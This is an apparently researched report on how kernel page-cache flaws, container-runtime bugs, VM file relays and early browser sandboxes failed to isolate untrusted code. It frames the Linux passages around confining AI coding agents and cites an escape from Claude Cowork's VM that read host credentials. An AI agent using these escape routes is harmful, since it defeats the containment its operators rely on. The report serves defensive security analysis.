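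Linux lets ordinary programs use the kernel's encryption through a module called algif_aead. When a program submits data from a file, the module can receive references to the file's cached pages. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) traces the vulnerability to a 2017 optimization that made the module use the same memory for input and output. One encryption routine also used the output area as scratch space and wrote four bytes past the end of its intended output. Those bytes could land in the cached copy of a file that the program was allowed to read but not change.

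According to the CERT Coordination Center, an ordinary user could choose the four bytes and write them to any file the user could read. Unlike Dirty COW, the attack did not depend on timing. The user could become administrator by altering the cached copy of a setuid program, and a published 732-byte script demonstrated this on many versions of Linux.

The specification for command-line agents described earlier lets a program write in its workspace W and read in W ∪ R, where R is a set of read-only locations. Suppose an agent under those rules could reach the encryption module on an affected kernel. The kernel would still enforce both file rules, but the set of files whose contents the agent could change would grow from

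W to W ∪ R,

at least as other programs see those files. In the table of operations, reading a file and using a local service are separate cells, and a designer might reasonably allow both. Copy Fail combined them into a write that the designer had refused.

### What an integrity check can miss

With Copy Fail, the kernel never marks the altered page as dirty, so it does not write the change to disk. VulnCheck found the same trait in related flaws from 2026. Programs can keep using the altered version while the disk holds the original. If the kernel drops the page or the machine restarts, the original comes back and the direct evidence of the change disappears.

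CERT Coordination Center warns that the change can bypass checksums, the short values that security tools calculate from a file's contents to detect alterations. However, ordinary reads also use the altered page, so a tool that reads the file normally while the page is still in the cache should get the altered contents. A summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* (2026) therefore seems too broad when it states that checksum-based monitoring detects nothing.

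The warning does hold for a tool that reads the disk directly or one that runs after the kernel has dropped the page. Tools that recheck only files with a new modification date would probably miss the change too, because the change bypasses the normal file-writing code, which updates that date. Someone who reviews an overlay's upper layer would find no sign of the change, and discarding that layer would leave the altered page in the cache.

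### The patch and the attacks

Sources disagree about which Linux kernel version was the first affected by Copy Fail. CERT Coordination Center gives 4.17, "released 2017". *Re* (James, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, quotes a version record that dates the flaw to 4.14 and lists fixes in 6.18.22, 6.19.12 and 7.0. *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Stanescu, 2026) lists Ubuntu's 4.15 kernels as affected and its 4.4 kernels as unaffected, which is consistent with 4.14 but not 4.17. The University of Toronto also gives 4.14 and dates it to 2017, so CERT Coordination Center is probably right about the year but not the version.

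The kernel's security team received the report on 23 March, and on 1 April developers committed a fix that made the module use separate memory for input and output again. When the flaw became public four weeks later, James pointed out that kernel branches older than 6.18 still had no fix. Ubuntu first issued an update that disabled the module, then released fixed kernels, which users had to install before restarting their machines. Some common business versions of Linux had the module built into the kernel, so it couldn't be disabled as a separate component. CERT Coordination Center describes a start-up setting for those versions.

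Attackers quickly exploited Copy Fail. The University of Toronto cited reports of attacks on 30 April. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 1 May, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026). A copy of the catalogue entry at GCVE, a vulnerability database, gives 15 May as the deadline for action and lists ransomware use as unknown.

Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) estimates that the flaw put at risk a significant share of Linux workloads in the cloud and millions of Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that run containers). SecurityWeek, reporting on Microsoft's findings, described actual attacks at that point as minimal.

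### The same mistake in network code

Dirty Frag followed on 7 May. It consists of two flaws, CVE-2026-43284 in the code for IPsec, which encrypts network traffic, and CVE-2026-43500 in the code for RxRPC, a protocol used by a distributed filesystem. Ubuntu's *USN-8440-1* attributes Dirty Frag to the kernel's mishandling of shared pieces of pages in network buffers.

The University of Toronto's *Linux kernel privilege escalation vulnerability “Dirty Flag”* (2026), which misnames Dirty Frag, reports that Hyunwoo Kim published the research before official patches existed. It describes the attack as a chain of the two flaws. But Ubuntu's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (2026) treats them as independent and warns that disabling the modules for only one would leave the other exploitable. Disabling the modules for both could break virtual private networks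 that rely on IPsec.

Ubuntu lists releases from 18.04 to 26.04 as affected by Dirty Frag. Copy Fail did not affect 26.04, and fixing it on the older releases would not have fixed Dirty Frag.

The pedit COW flaw (CVE-2026-46331), which received its CVE number on 16 June, was in kernel code that edits network packets. This time the code did copy shared data before an edit, but according to Debian's *CVE-2026-46331*, the kernel calculated how much to copy before it had worked out exactly where every edit would fall. For example, if it copied bytes 0 to 99 and an edit then changed bytes 90 to 109, the last ten bytes of the edit would go to memory that might still be shared. The fix calculates the range for each edit after the kernel has worked out that edit's actual position.

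According to Ubuntu's *pedit COW kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations*, pedit COW was recognized on 26 June as a way to gain administrator privileges. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* likens the vulnerability to Copy Fail and notes that exploiting it doesn't require a race condition. Debian had by then fixed its trixie release, but versions 11 and 12 remained vulnerable.

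| Flaw | Disclosed | Route to shared memory | Why the protection failed | Known range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty COW | October 2016 | Memory mapping | Copy-on-write depended on timing | Linux 2.6.22 onward, until fixed |
| Dirty Pipe | March 2022 | Pipe | The kernel left an old flag set | Flaw from Linux 4.9, known attack from 5.8 |
| Copy Fail | April 2026 | Encryption module | Input and output used the same memory | Linux 4.14 onward, until fixed |
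| Dirty Frag | May 2026 | IPsec and RxRPC | The kernel mishandled shared pieces of pages | Ubuntu 18.04 to 26.04 |
| pedit COW | June 2026 | Packet editing | The kernel copied too little | Ubuntu 18.04 to 25.10; 26.04 blocks the known route |

Each fix closed one route, but others kept turning up. *DirtyClone Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability fixes available* (Stanescu, 2026) describes another flaw in the same components as Dirty Frag. The safety of a read-only file on a shared kernel therefore depends on all the kernel code that a sandboxed program can cause to handle the file's pages. Blocking access to unneeded code helps, and the CERT Coordination Center recommends stopping containers from opening connections to the encryption module. The summary on Schneier's blog warns that the usual default filter for containers did not block these connections.

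### Containers and virtual machines

The University of Toronto notes that containers share the page cache with each other and the host, so one container can alter a program that other containers or the host also use. In the earlier example, A could change what B runs even though each has its own writable layer. Taking control of the host is a further step. On 30 April, Stanescu wrote that Copy Fail might make container escapes possible, but that nobody had yet published a demonstration. As with the overlay flaws, an AI agent with a shell would already have the local access needed to try.

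A VM has its own kernel and therefore its own page cache. CERT Coordination Center notes that Copy Fail can still affect the kernel inside a VM, so a program there could become administrator of the guest (the simulated computer). Containers in the same VM would still share a cache. But the hardware keeps the guest's memory separate from the host's, and the flaw "cannot be directly leveraged" to escape from the guest to the host.

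That protection covers memory, but a user may also have given the guest access to files on the host. An administrator inside the guest can use that access. This is how pedit COW became one step in an escape from Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*.

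## Why do containers isolate some resources and not others?

A program called a container runtime builds each container from several Linux kernel features, each controlling something different, because the kernel has no single container feature. Containers share whatever these features don't cover, which is why two containers can use the same page cache. The runtime usually runs on the host with administrator privileges, and several well-known container escapes began with an error in how it set up the boundary.

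### The parts of a container

Containers get much of their isolation from namespaces. The Linux manual page *namespaces(7)*, written by Kerrisk, describes a namespace as a wrapper around a global resource that makes it appear to the processes inside that they have their own copy. Changes to the resource are visible to other processes in the namespace but not to processes outside it. The page lists eight kinds of namespace.

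| Namespace | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Mount | Mount points, and so which files a process can find by name |
| Network | Network devices, network settings and ports |
| Process ID | The numbers that identify running processes |
| User | User and group identities |
| IPC | Two systems that processes use to exchange messages and share memory |
| UTS | The machine's host name and domain name |
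| Cgroup | The starting directory for control groups |
| Time | Clocks that count up from a starting point, such as the time since start-up |

Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and other resources a container can use. They help protect against denial of service but don't keep data secret.

The runtime also drops most of the administrator's capabilities, the separate powers that the overlay flaws let ordinary users regain. It installs a system-call filter (seccomp) that rejects certain kinds of request to the kernel. Many systems add mandatory access rules through SELinux or AppArmor, which apply even to a process that runs as administrator.

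When a program in a container tries to open a file, the system-call filter checks whether the program may make that kind of call, but it can't read the file's name. The mount namespace determines which file the name refers to. The kernel then compares the file's permissions with the program's identity and capabilities, and SELinux or AppArmor applies its own rules. If a mistake in the runtime makes a harmless name refer to a dangerous file, the filter can't detect the mistake.

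According to Docker, its default filter is a list of permitted system calls, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse by default, but the list is long. An older guide from Red Hat counted 44 blocked calls out of more than 300, which left more than 250 through which a container could reach the host's kernel. The guide warned that a stricter filter would reduce compatibility with applications.

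### What the namespaces leave out

The kernel keyring, where programs can store passwords and encryption keys, has no namespace. Docker says this is why its filter blocks the call that adds a key. An operator who switches to a looser filter could therefore expose the keyring without changing any namespace. Docker's filter also blocks a call that could let a container switch off its own resource limits.

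Containers also share the machine's time of day. The time namespace isolates only the monotonic and boot-time clocks, so a container with permission to set the date would change it for the whole machine.

Many kernel settings apply to the whole machine. Linux presents them as special files, which programs read and write like ordinary files, although they aren't stored on disk. Some of these files control helper programs that the kernel itself starts, outside every namespace and with full host privileges. Containers need some of these files to work, so the runtime has to hide or write-protect the dangerous ones individually.

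User identities do have a namespace, but many containers don't use it. Dileo (2020) noted in *Technical Advisory* that most container platforms at the time did not. Without a separate user namespace, the container's administrator has user ID 0, the same as the host's administrator, and only the other isolation mechanisms limit what that user can do.

### Control sockets reached through the network

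containerd is a program that manages containers for Docker and many Kubernetes systems. For each container it starts a helper called a shim, which runs as the host's administrator and takes instructions through a socket. Most local sockets have a file name, so the mount namespace can hide them. The shims used abstract sockets, which have no file. Linux assigns these to the network namespace instead.

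A container that shared the host's network could therefore reach the shims' sockets even though it couldn't see the host's files. *CVE-2020-15257* (Karp, 2020), the containerd maintainers' advisory, says the shim restricted access only by checking that the caller had user ID 0. The administrator of a container without a user namespace passed that check. A malicious container could then have the shim read or change host files, or run commands as the host's administrator.

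Dileo, who found the flaw while working at the security company NCC Group, recommended using sockets with a file path or with no name at all. If a socket has a path, the mount namespace controls access to it. Users who upgraded to the fixed versions also had to restart their containers, because the old shims kept running.

NCC Group reported the flaw on 3 June 2020. Twelve days later the maintainers declined to treat it as a vulnerability, though they planned a fix for future versions. They changed their position in October, after NCC Group had announced that it would publish. Their first view has some merit, since the flaw only mattered if someone had chosen to share the host's network, and Karp strongly advises against sharing any namespace with the host. But a user who shares the network expects a container to see network traffic, and would hardly expect it to gain control of the machine.

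Docker Desktop had a similar flaw, CVE-2025-9074, on a much larger scale because it didn't require a shared host network. Docker Desktop runs containers on personal computers, using a component called Docker Engine to create and control them. A container can normally control the engine only if the user gives it access to the engine's socket. Docker disclosed in August 2025 that a malicious container could reach the engine without that access and launch more containers. Boulet, a security researcher quoted in The Hacker News' *Container Escape Vulnerability* (2025), attributed this to an internal network interface that any container could contact without authentication.

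The effects depended on the operating system. On Windows, according to The Hacker News, the researcher Dugre found that an attacker could access the whole filesystem as an administrator and then take over the machine. In *CVE-2025-9074*, Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, more cautiously says that access to the host drive was possible in some circumstances, with the privileges of the user running Docker Desktop. On a Mac, the operating system asked for the user's permission before sharing a personal folder, and Docker Desktop did not run as administrator. An attacker still gained control of every container and could change the application's settings without any prompt. The Linux version was unaffected because its engine used a control point in the filesystem, much as Dileo had recommended for containerd.

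Enhanced Container Isolation, an optional Docker feature meant to strengthen the boundary, did not protect against the flaw. In August 2025 CISA recorded only demonstration code for it, but a GCVE entry from that December marks the flaw as exploited.

### References that stayed open

Mount namespaces restrict which files a program can find by name, but a reference to a file the program has already opened keeps working even if the program can no longer find that file. So when a runtime crosses from the host into a container, it has to drop its references to host objects before the container's program can use them.

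runc, the most popular runtime, has failed at this twice. CERT-EU's *RunC Vulnerability Affecting Container Management Systems* (2019) lists it as the default for Docker, containerd, Podman and CRI-O, so one mistake in runc affects all four.

*CVE-2019-5736* (Sarai, 2019), a notice by one of runc's maintainers, describes how a container could overwrite the host's copy of runc and so run code as the host's administrator. The container reached the file through a reference to the running program. The attack worked only if someone started a container from the attacker's image or attached a new process to a container the attacker had already been able to change. The fix makes runc use a copy of itself, so the original is never exposed.

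The default AppArmor rules did not stop this attack. On Fedora, a version of Linux, SELinux stopped it for one Docker package but not another, because the two ran container processes under different labels. A user namespace blocked it as long as no user inside the container was mapped to the host's administrator account.

Sarai (2024), in *runc*, explains that runc still held an open reference to a host directory when it set the container's working directory, the place where a program starts looking for files. runc did not check that the working directory was inside the container, so a malicious image could start in the host directory and reach the rest of the host's files. The fixed version makes that check and closes references it no longer needs. In this case, user namespaces and SELinux could reduce the damage but could not prevent the escape.

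The repair for the 2019 flaw helped cause the next one. Brockmeier (2024), in *Another runc container breakout*, reports that the 2019 flaw led Sarai to work on a new system call for opening files safely when an attacker might control their names. When runc switched to that call, the change introduced one of the leaked references. A runtime has to use references while it sets up the container, because a name can come to point to a different file. Those references keep pointing to the same files, which makes them dangerous too, so the runtime has to close them all after setup.

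By February 2024, Brockmeier had seen no reports of widespread attacks through container flaws, but could not say whether this was due to careful maintenance or the difficulty of the attacks. In June 2026, CISA warned that attackers were exploiting one such flaw, a Linux kernel flaw from 2022 called CVE-2022-0492, according to iThome's *容器逃逸* ("Container escape"), a Taiwanese news page.

### Protections applied to the wrong file

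*runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, November 2025) disclosed three flaws that could each lead to a full escape from the container. All three involved the special files that control the kernel.

runc hides a dangerous special file by covering it with the null device, a dummy file that is always empty. It trusted whatever it found under the null device's name inside the container, without checking that this was the real device. A malicious container could make runc expose a special file for writing when it was supposed to be hiding one (CVE-2025-31133). runc made the same mistake when it set up the container's console, the channel for typed input and output (CVE-2025-52565).

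The remaining flaw, CVE-2025-52881, affected runc's own writes. To put a container under SELinux or AppArmor, runc writes a label to a special file. After an earlier flaw, the maintainers made runc check that the file was of the right general type, but not which file it was. The label could therefore go to a file where it had no effect, and the container would run without the SELinux or AppArmor rules. In a worse variant, the misdirected write could crash the host or change a kernel setting.

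The mount namespace was already in place when runc made the two mounting mistakes, and it kept the host's ordinary files out of reach. It couldn't isolate special files, because they give access to the same kernel wherever they appear.

The other defences each stopped some attacks but not others. Docker's default AppArmor rules stopped the null-device attack but not the console attack, and SELinux did the reverse. The label flaw could disable either one, so using both did not guarantee protection. A user namespace that excluded the host's administrator protected against the null-device and console attacks. Sarai recommended countering the label flaw by running the runtime itself without administrator privileges, which would block most of the misdirected writes.

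All three attacks required a container with an unusual mount configuration, so people who ran only trusted images were not exposed. Building an image from someone else's instructions carried the same risk as running their image. The fix took more than twenty patches, and the maintainers also reviewed every place where runc writes to a file. Two other runtimes, crun and youki, had similar flaws.

Complete mediation failed here during start-up, when runc had to act on files chosen by the container's author before all the container's restrictions were in force. It did so with more authority than the container was supposed to have.

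A milder case followed in June 2026. Sarai (2026), in *CVE-2026-41579*, reports that a malicious image could make runc delete host files with one particular name, or create a few links with fixed names in a host directory. The maintainers rated its severity 3.3 out of 10. Docker users were safe because Docker puts a read-only layer over the image, which hid the misleading entry from runc. Podman and containerd add no such layer. The fix makes runc use references to the directory it has opened, so a name can no longer redirect it.

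| Case | What stayed isolated | What was left open | Affected | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| runc, 2019 (CVE-2019-5736) | Host files, by name | Reference to the runc program | runc up to 1.0-rc6; Docker before 18.09.2 | Docker 18.09.2 |
| containerd, 2020 (CVE-2020-15257) | Host files | Shim's control socket | Containers with the host's network, user ID 0 and no user namespace | containerd 1.3.9 and 1.4.3 |
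| runc, 2024 (CVE-2024-21626) | Host files, by full path | Reference to a host directory | runc 1.0.0-rc93 to 1.1.11 | runc 1.1.12 |
| Docker Desktop, 2025 (CVE-2025-9074) | The engine's socket | The engine's network interface | Versions from 4.25 on Windows and macOS | Docker Desktop 4.44.3 |
| runc, 2025 (three flaws) | Ordinary host files | Special kernel files | All versions, or 1.0.0-rc3 onward for the console flaw | runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 |
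| runc, 2026 (CVE-2026-41579) | Contents of most host files | Limited deletion and link-making | Podman and containerd users who ran a malicious image | runc 1.3.6, 1.4.3 and 1.5.0-rc.3 |

The affected runc and Docker versions for 2019 come from Canonical's *CVE-2019-5736* (2019).

### Openings that users choose

Some containers have the same access without any software flaw. Users sometimes mount Docker Engine's control socket inside a container so that it can build or manage other containers. That container can then use the engine to create a new container with access to the host's files, which is roughly what CVE-2025-9074 allowed by accident. Sharing the host's network removes the network namespace. Privileged mode removes the most isolation, because it gives the container all the administrator's capabilities and access to the host's devices, and turns off the default system-call filter.

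These settings have legitimate uses, and updating the software leaves them as they are. An operator has to look for them in the configuration.

Flaws can also weaken the limits on access that was granted deliberately. Docker lets businesses restrict which commands a container can send through a mounted control socket. Docker reported in September 2025 that Docker Desktop 4.46.0 ignored the configuration for these restrictions, so a container that an administrator had tried to limit to a few commands could use the whole interface. Because of a flaw from 2024, Docker's image-building tool BuildKit would start a container with elevated privileges on request, although it was supposed to do so only if its configuration allowed it and the user gave permission.

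Projects also disagree about whether a container escape is a security flaw or the result of an insecure setting. Sarai found that LXC, another container runtime, seemed to have bugs like the ones runc disclosed in November 2025. LXC considers containers without a user namespace fundamentally insecure, so it does not count escapes from them as security issues. runc's maintainers rated their bugs as high severity. The risk of running an untrusted program in such a container is similar under either policy.

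### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

Even a carefully configured container depends on the host's kernel. In September 2026, the security company DepthFirst published an attack on CVE-2026-80521, a flaw in how Linux cleans up the sockets that local processes use to talk to each other. According to The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026), the kernel could free memory that it later used, and a program in a container could exploit this to become the host's administrator. Docker's and Kubernetes' default filters allow these sockets because ordinary programs need them, so the attack could succeed even though the namespaces and the filter worked as configured.

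Linux developers fixed the flaw on 6 August, but Ubuntu had not released the fix when the attack code came out on 22 September. DepthFirst, which found the flaw with the help of its own AI model, concludes that organizations should stop treating containers as a security boundary. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one flaw, but Copy Fail and another kernel flaw in July 2026 had already given ordinary users administrator powers on the host.

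The alternatives put another layer between the program and the host's kernel. gVisor, an open-source project from Google, runs a second kernel as an ordinary program in user space. This kernel handles the container's system calls and makes a smaller set of calls to the host when it needs memory, files or network access. A container in gVisor would normally use gVisor's version of local sockets, so a flaw in the host's version should be much harder to reach. An attacker who exploited a flaw in gVisor would still face the restrictions around the gVisor process.

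A microVM is a VM with only a few simulated devices. DepthFirst recommends two such systems, Firecracker and Kata Containers, for untrusted work.

| | Plain container | gVisor | Small VM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel that handles the program's calls | The host's | gVisor's, in user space | The guest's |
| What still reaches the host's kernel | Every call the filter permits | The smaller set of calls gVisor makes | Work for simulated devices, such as network packets |
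| Page cache | Shared | Partly shared, because gVisor opens files through the host | Separate |
| Privileged helpers outside | Runtime and container manager | Runtime and container manager | VM software, and any folder server or socket relay |

The work a host does for its guests' simulated devices can be enough to allow an attack. PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), a flaw disclosed in October 2026, was in the Linux kernel's networking code, which a host uses to carry its guests' traffic. Vercel, a cloud company, runs each customer's code in a separate Firecracker VM. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that the researcher Paulos Yibelo used the flaw to read host memory from inside Vercel's live service, at about 32 bytes per packet. That limit is not much of an obstacle, since about 128 packets would leak as much as one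 4,096-byte page.

Yibelo also crashed a host and gained administrator control of one, but only on his own machines, which he had set up to match Vercel's. Vercel said that nobody in its security challenge had shown they could read a customer's files or secrets. The kernel had acted on a packet's checksum information without checking that it pointed to a sensible part of the packet. The fix, which its author describes as partial, adds that check in five places.

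Small VMs for coding agents have a further weakness because users want the agent to work on files on the host. Docker Sandboxes gives each agent its own VM, and a server on the host passes files between the shared project folder and the VM. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026), this server could follow a link out of the folder when it reopened a deleted file. On a Mac, a program in the VM could then read or change any file available to the host account that ran the VM (CVE-2026-77179). Docker had documented since March that the product would not follow such links.

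The relay that connects the guest to sockets in the project folder had a flaw similar to the one in Janus. It checked that a socket's name was inside the folder and then used the name again to connect, but by then the name could lead to a socket elsewhere on the host (CVE-2026-79994). Docker fixed both flaws in version 0.42.0 on 7 September 2026 and reported no attacks. For users who could not update yet, it recommended using clone mode and avoiding writable host folders.

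## What did early browser sandboxes leave open, and how were the gaps closed?

Almost every web page contains code from strangers. In mid-2000s browsers, a flaw in the part that handles pages could give an attacker all of the user's access to the machine. Between 2007 and 2021, browser makers stopped hijacked pages first from changing the user's files, then from reading them, and finally from reading other websites' data.

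### Writes before reads

Windows Vista, released in early 2007, gave every process and every protected object, such as a file, an integrity level. A process could not write to an object above its own level. Internet Explorer 7 used this rule in Protected Mode, which was on by default and ran the browser at a low level even if the user was an administrator. Code that took over the browser therefore could not easily alter the user's documents or install a program.

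Barth, Jackson and Reis pointed out in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (2008) that an attacker who hijacked the browser could still read the user's files and send them out. Internet Explorer 8 moved tabs into separate processes but kept the same rules, so an attacker could still read those files.

Some legitimate tasks needed more access than a low-level process had. Microsoft's *Application Compatibility* describes two brokers for them. One saved files outside the low-level folders. The other ran with administrator privileges and installed ActiveX controls, a kind of add-in. If a site stopped working, the quick remedy was to add it to a list of trusted sites, where Protected Mode was off by default.

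Adobe also started with writes when it sandboxed Reader, its PDF viewer. Reader X came out in November 2010, after a year in which attacks on the program rose sharply, according to Dark Reading's *What Adobe's New PDF Sandbox Really Means For Attackers* (2010). Its sandbox, also called Protected Mode, ran the code that parses and draws a PDF in a process with few privileges and used a broker for everything else. eWeek's *Adobe Reader X Sandboxing Security Technology Arrives* reported that the first release covered all write calls. Adobe planned to cover reads later but had not decided when.

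The Adobe Reader X sandbox did not prevent unauthorized reading of files or of the registry, where Windows keeps its settings, and it did not restrict the network or the clipboard. A malicious PDF could therefore read a document and send it away without writing anything to the disk. Greamo worked for a security company and was arguing for a more comprehensive kind of product in *Assessing the Adobe Reader X Sandbox*, but took this list of limits from Adobe's own engineers.

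Adobe added read restrictions two years later, in Reader XI. According to SecurityWeek, the original sandbox had concentrated on stopping attackers from installing malware or recording keystrokes. It seems to have done that fairly well. Krebs on Security (2012) wrote in November that the protection had held until then, although Group-IB, a Moscow company, said criminals were selling an exploit for Reader X and XI for up to $50,000. Adobe was still investigating the claim.

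### A renderer and a broker

Google released its Chrome browser, which is based on the open-source Chromium project, in September 2008. In the Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008), the developers admitted that perfect code was almost impossible in a project of that size and said they had therefore built a sandbox for when something went wrong.

Barth and colleagues described a browser with two parts. The rendering engine, or renderer, turns a page's code into a picture and runs inside the sandbox. The other part, which they called the browser kernel, has the user's full access and handles the disk, the network and the screen. It is a broker and is unrelated to the operating system's kernel.

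The broker treats the renderer as a black box that takes in a page's code and returns an image. The renderer does most of the risky parsing, even for a website's small icon. The broker downloads the icon file without decoding it, has a renderer decode it, and copies the resulting pixels to the screen. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the image decoder therefore controls a renderer but not the broker.

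Windows decides what a process may use by looking at its access token, a set of credentials. Chromium restricts the renderer's token so heavily that nearly every check fails, for reads as well as writes. The sandbox also limits the renderer's ability to start processes and use the clipboard. For most other things the renderer has to ask the broker, which follows a few broad rules:

- It uploads a file only if the user has picked that file in a dialog or dragged it onto the page.
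- It saves downloads in one designated folder and refuses certain dangerous file names.
- It fetches any web address for any renderer, but most renderers cannot use it to fetch a file from the user's disk.
- It passes on the user's keystrokes only while the page has the focus.

The upload rule is a neat answer to Hardy's confused deputy problem. The broker can read any of the user's files, but it does not use that authority on a file name supplied by the renderer. The user grants permission by choosing the file, and that permission lasts only as long as the renderer does.

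The sandbox left a few kinds of access unchecked. Windows makes no access checks on FAT32 drives, which included many USB sticks, so a hijacked renderer could read and write them. Some third-party programs also created objects without a list of who could use them, and Windows let any program use those objects.

### Counting the flaws it would have confined

Barth and colleagues estimated the benefit by working out which part of Chromium would have contained each of the 129 flaws that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari fixed between July 2007 and July 2008.

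| Part of Chromium | All flaws | Flaws that let an attacker run any code |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer | 87 | 38 |
| Broker | 33 | 11 |
| Could not be classified | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 129 | 54 |

The sandbox would have confined 38 of the 54 most serious flaws, or about 70%. An attacker exploiting a confined flaw could still have used the renderer and sent requests to the broker. Barth and colleagues warned that the number of flaws is a poor measure of security, partly because vendors count them differently. A single Firefox entry often covered 20 or 30 separate bugs.

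In eight of the 11 serious flaws in the broker, the browser passed input to the operating system without checking it properly. Putting more of the browser in a sandbox would not have helped much, because some part of it has to make those system calls. The broker was also much larger than the small monitor Anderson had wanted, with about 700,000 lines of code compared with about a million in the renderer.

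### What the 2008 design left out

Chromium's sandbox was meant to stop an attacker from installing lasting malware, recording what the user typed into other programs, or stealing files. Barth and colleagues stated that an attacker who took over a renderer could still act as any website, obtain every site's cookies (the records that keep a user logged in), and read all the passwords saved in the browser. The attacker could also fetch pages from servers inside a company's private network, or turn a window showing a legitimate site into a convincing fake.

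They found a flaw at this boundary before Chrome's first public release. The renderer's parser for XML, a data format, let a malicious page include content from an address the attacker chose. The broker blocked requests for files on the user's disk but fetched content from other websites as usual, which let the malicious page read it. The broker could not have blocked those requests without also blocking ordinary ones, such as a request for an image hosted on another site.

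Plug-ins, separate programs such as Adobe's Flash Player that handled content the browser couldn't, left a bigger gap. Chromium ran each one outside the sandbox with the user's full privileges, because existing plug-ins were designed to run with almost no restrictions. Flash, for example, used the microphone and webcam and wrote to the disk to update itself. Plug-in makers also expected one copy to serve the whole browser, so Chromium could not put a copy in each renderer. An experimental setting ran plug-ins in the sandbox but could break them.

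Browser makers largely solved this problem by removing plug-ins. In *Site Isolation*, Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019) listed Flash, Java applets and an old plug-in interface among the targets disappearing from the web. Attackers were turning to the data websites hold about their users, which the sandbox had never protected.

### Keeping websites apart

Chromium originally used roughly one renderer process per tab, but one tab can show several websites. If a news page embedded a frame from a shop, both ran in the same process, and only checks inside the renderer kept them apart. Reis and colleagues found 94 bugs reported in Chrome from 2014 to 2018 that let an attacker get around those checks.

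Spectre, a class of attack made public in January 2018, does not need such a bug. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them before the prediction is confirmed. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work has already changed which data sits in its cache, a small, very fast memory. By timing how long it takes to reach different pieces of data, a program can infer what the discarded instructions read. JavaScript on a web page can do this too, so one page could read another page's data in the same process even when all the browser's own checks worked correctly. This is a covert channel of the kind Lampson described, with the processor as the shared resource.

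Browser makers first tried giving web pages less precise clocks and changing how browsers compiled JavaScript. Reis and colleagues considered neither approach good enough, because attackers can build their own clocks or amplify timing differences, and the compiler changes could not cover every variant of the attack. Those changes also slowed some programs by up to 15%.

Because code may be able to read everything in its own process, Site Isolation keeps other websites' data out of that process. Chrome locks each renderer to one site, so the embedded shop in the example above would get its own renderer. When a renderer requests cookies, saved passwords or stored data, the broker checks the request against the site to which it has locked that renderer. Previously, the broker relied on the renderer to identify the site.

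Separate processes alone would not be enough, because web pages routinely load images and scripts from other sites. An attacker could request private data as if it were an image. The data would not display, but it would already be in the renderer's memory. Chrome therefore inspects responses from other sites and withholds those it can confirm are HTML, XML or JSON, which often carry private data.

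According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Google turned on Site Isolation for all sites in the desktop version of Chrome 67. The mid-2018 release followed five years of work, in which developers added or changed about 450,000 lines of code. They had begun long before Spectre, to defend against hijacked renderers. On Android, where memory is scarcer, Chrome 77 isolated only sites that users log into.

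Reis and colleagues measured the feature's overhead in October 2018 by comparing equal groups of Windows users with and without it. The median number of renderers rose from 4.4 to 6.2, but each one was smaller, so median total memory use rose only from 610 to 685 MB. Across the whole range of users, memory overhead was 9–13%. Pages took at most 2.25% longer to first show content. The memory overhead could be much higher for a single complicated page. One that needed ten renderers used 89% more memory when it was the only page open.

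Several gaps remained. Chrome treats all addresses under one registered domain as a single site, so they can share a process. Images, video and scripts from other sites still enter the renderer. The filter lets through anything it can't identify, because stricter filtering would break too many pages. Stopping attacks that read from other processes or the kernel requires fixes in the hardware or operating system.

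In the six months before Site Isolation, Google received nine reports of bugs that bypassed the old checks between websites. It received two in the next six months, both mitigated by Site Isolation, though these numbers are small and cover a short period. Researchers also found bugs in the areas left open, including 14 that exposed images or media from other sites. Other bugs let an attacker bypass the new boundary. PortSwigger's *Confining untrustworthy code* quotes Oskov on fixes for such bypasses in several browser features.

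Mozilla began introducing its own version of site isolation in Firefox in 2021. Mozilla's Anny Gakhokidze, quoted by The Hacker News (2021), said process separation was the only way to provide the memory protection that Spectre made necessary.

### Firefox's levels and the graphics problem

Mozilla tightened the sandbox around Firefox's page processes in numbered levels. Mozilla's *Security/Sandbox* lists the Linux levels, each of which keeps the restrictions of earlier levels.

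| Level | What it adds | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocks many system calls, including those that start a process | |
| 2 | Blocks writing to files | Shared memory, the temporary folder, video hardware |
| 3 | Blocks reading most files | Fonts, themes, shared data and program libraries |
| 4 | Blocks the network and local sockets | |

Firefox on Linux also restricted writes before reads, and the exceptions at level 3 suggest a practical reason. A process that draws web pages needs to read fonts and program libraries, whose locations vary between versions of Linux. Mozilla provides a setting for adding readable locations so that Firefox keeps working on unusual systems.

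The levels on other systems cover different things. On a Mac, level 3 blocked the camera and most of the user's files but still allowed microphone access, which Mozilla's developers were working to remove.

Graphics made page processes harder to restrict. Firefox's page processes communicated directly with the graphics processor, which Mozilla noted required low-level system functions. Attackers had often used flaws in such functions to gain privileges. On Windows, direct access to the graphics processor also prevented page processes from running at the strictest integrity level.

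Chrome moved this work into a separate graphics process with a looser sandbox than its renderers had. Forshaw (2020), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, found that Firefox's page processes effectively ran at that looser level. Running several processes at that level made it possible to escape the sandbox. Firefox used Chromium's sandbox code on Windows, so Forshaw added an option to that code, which Mozilla used to close the gap.

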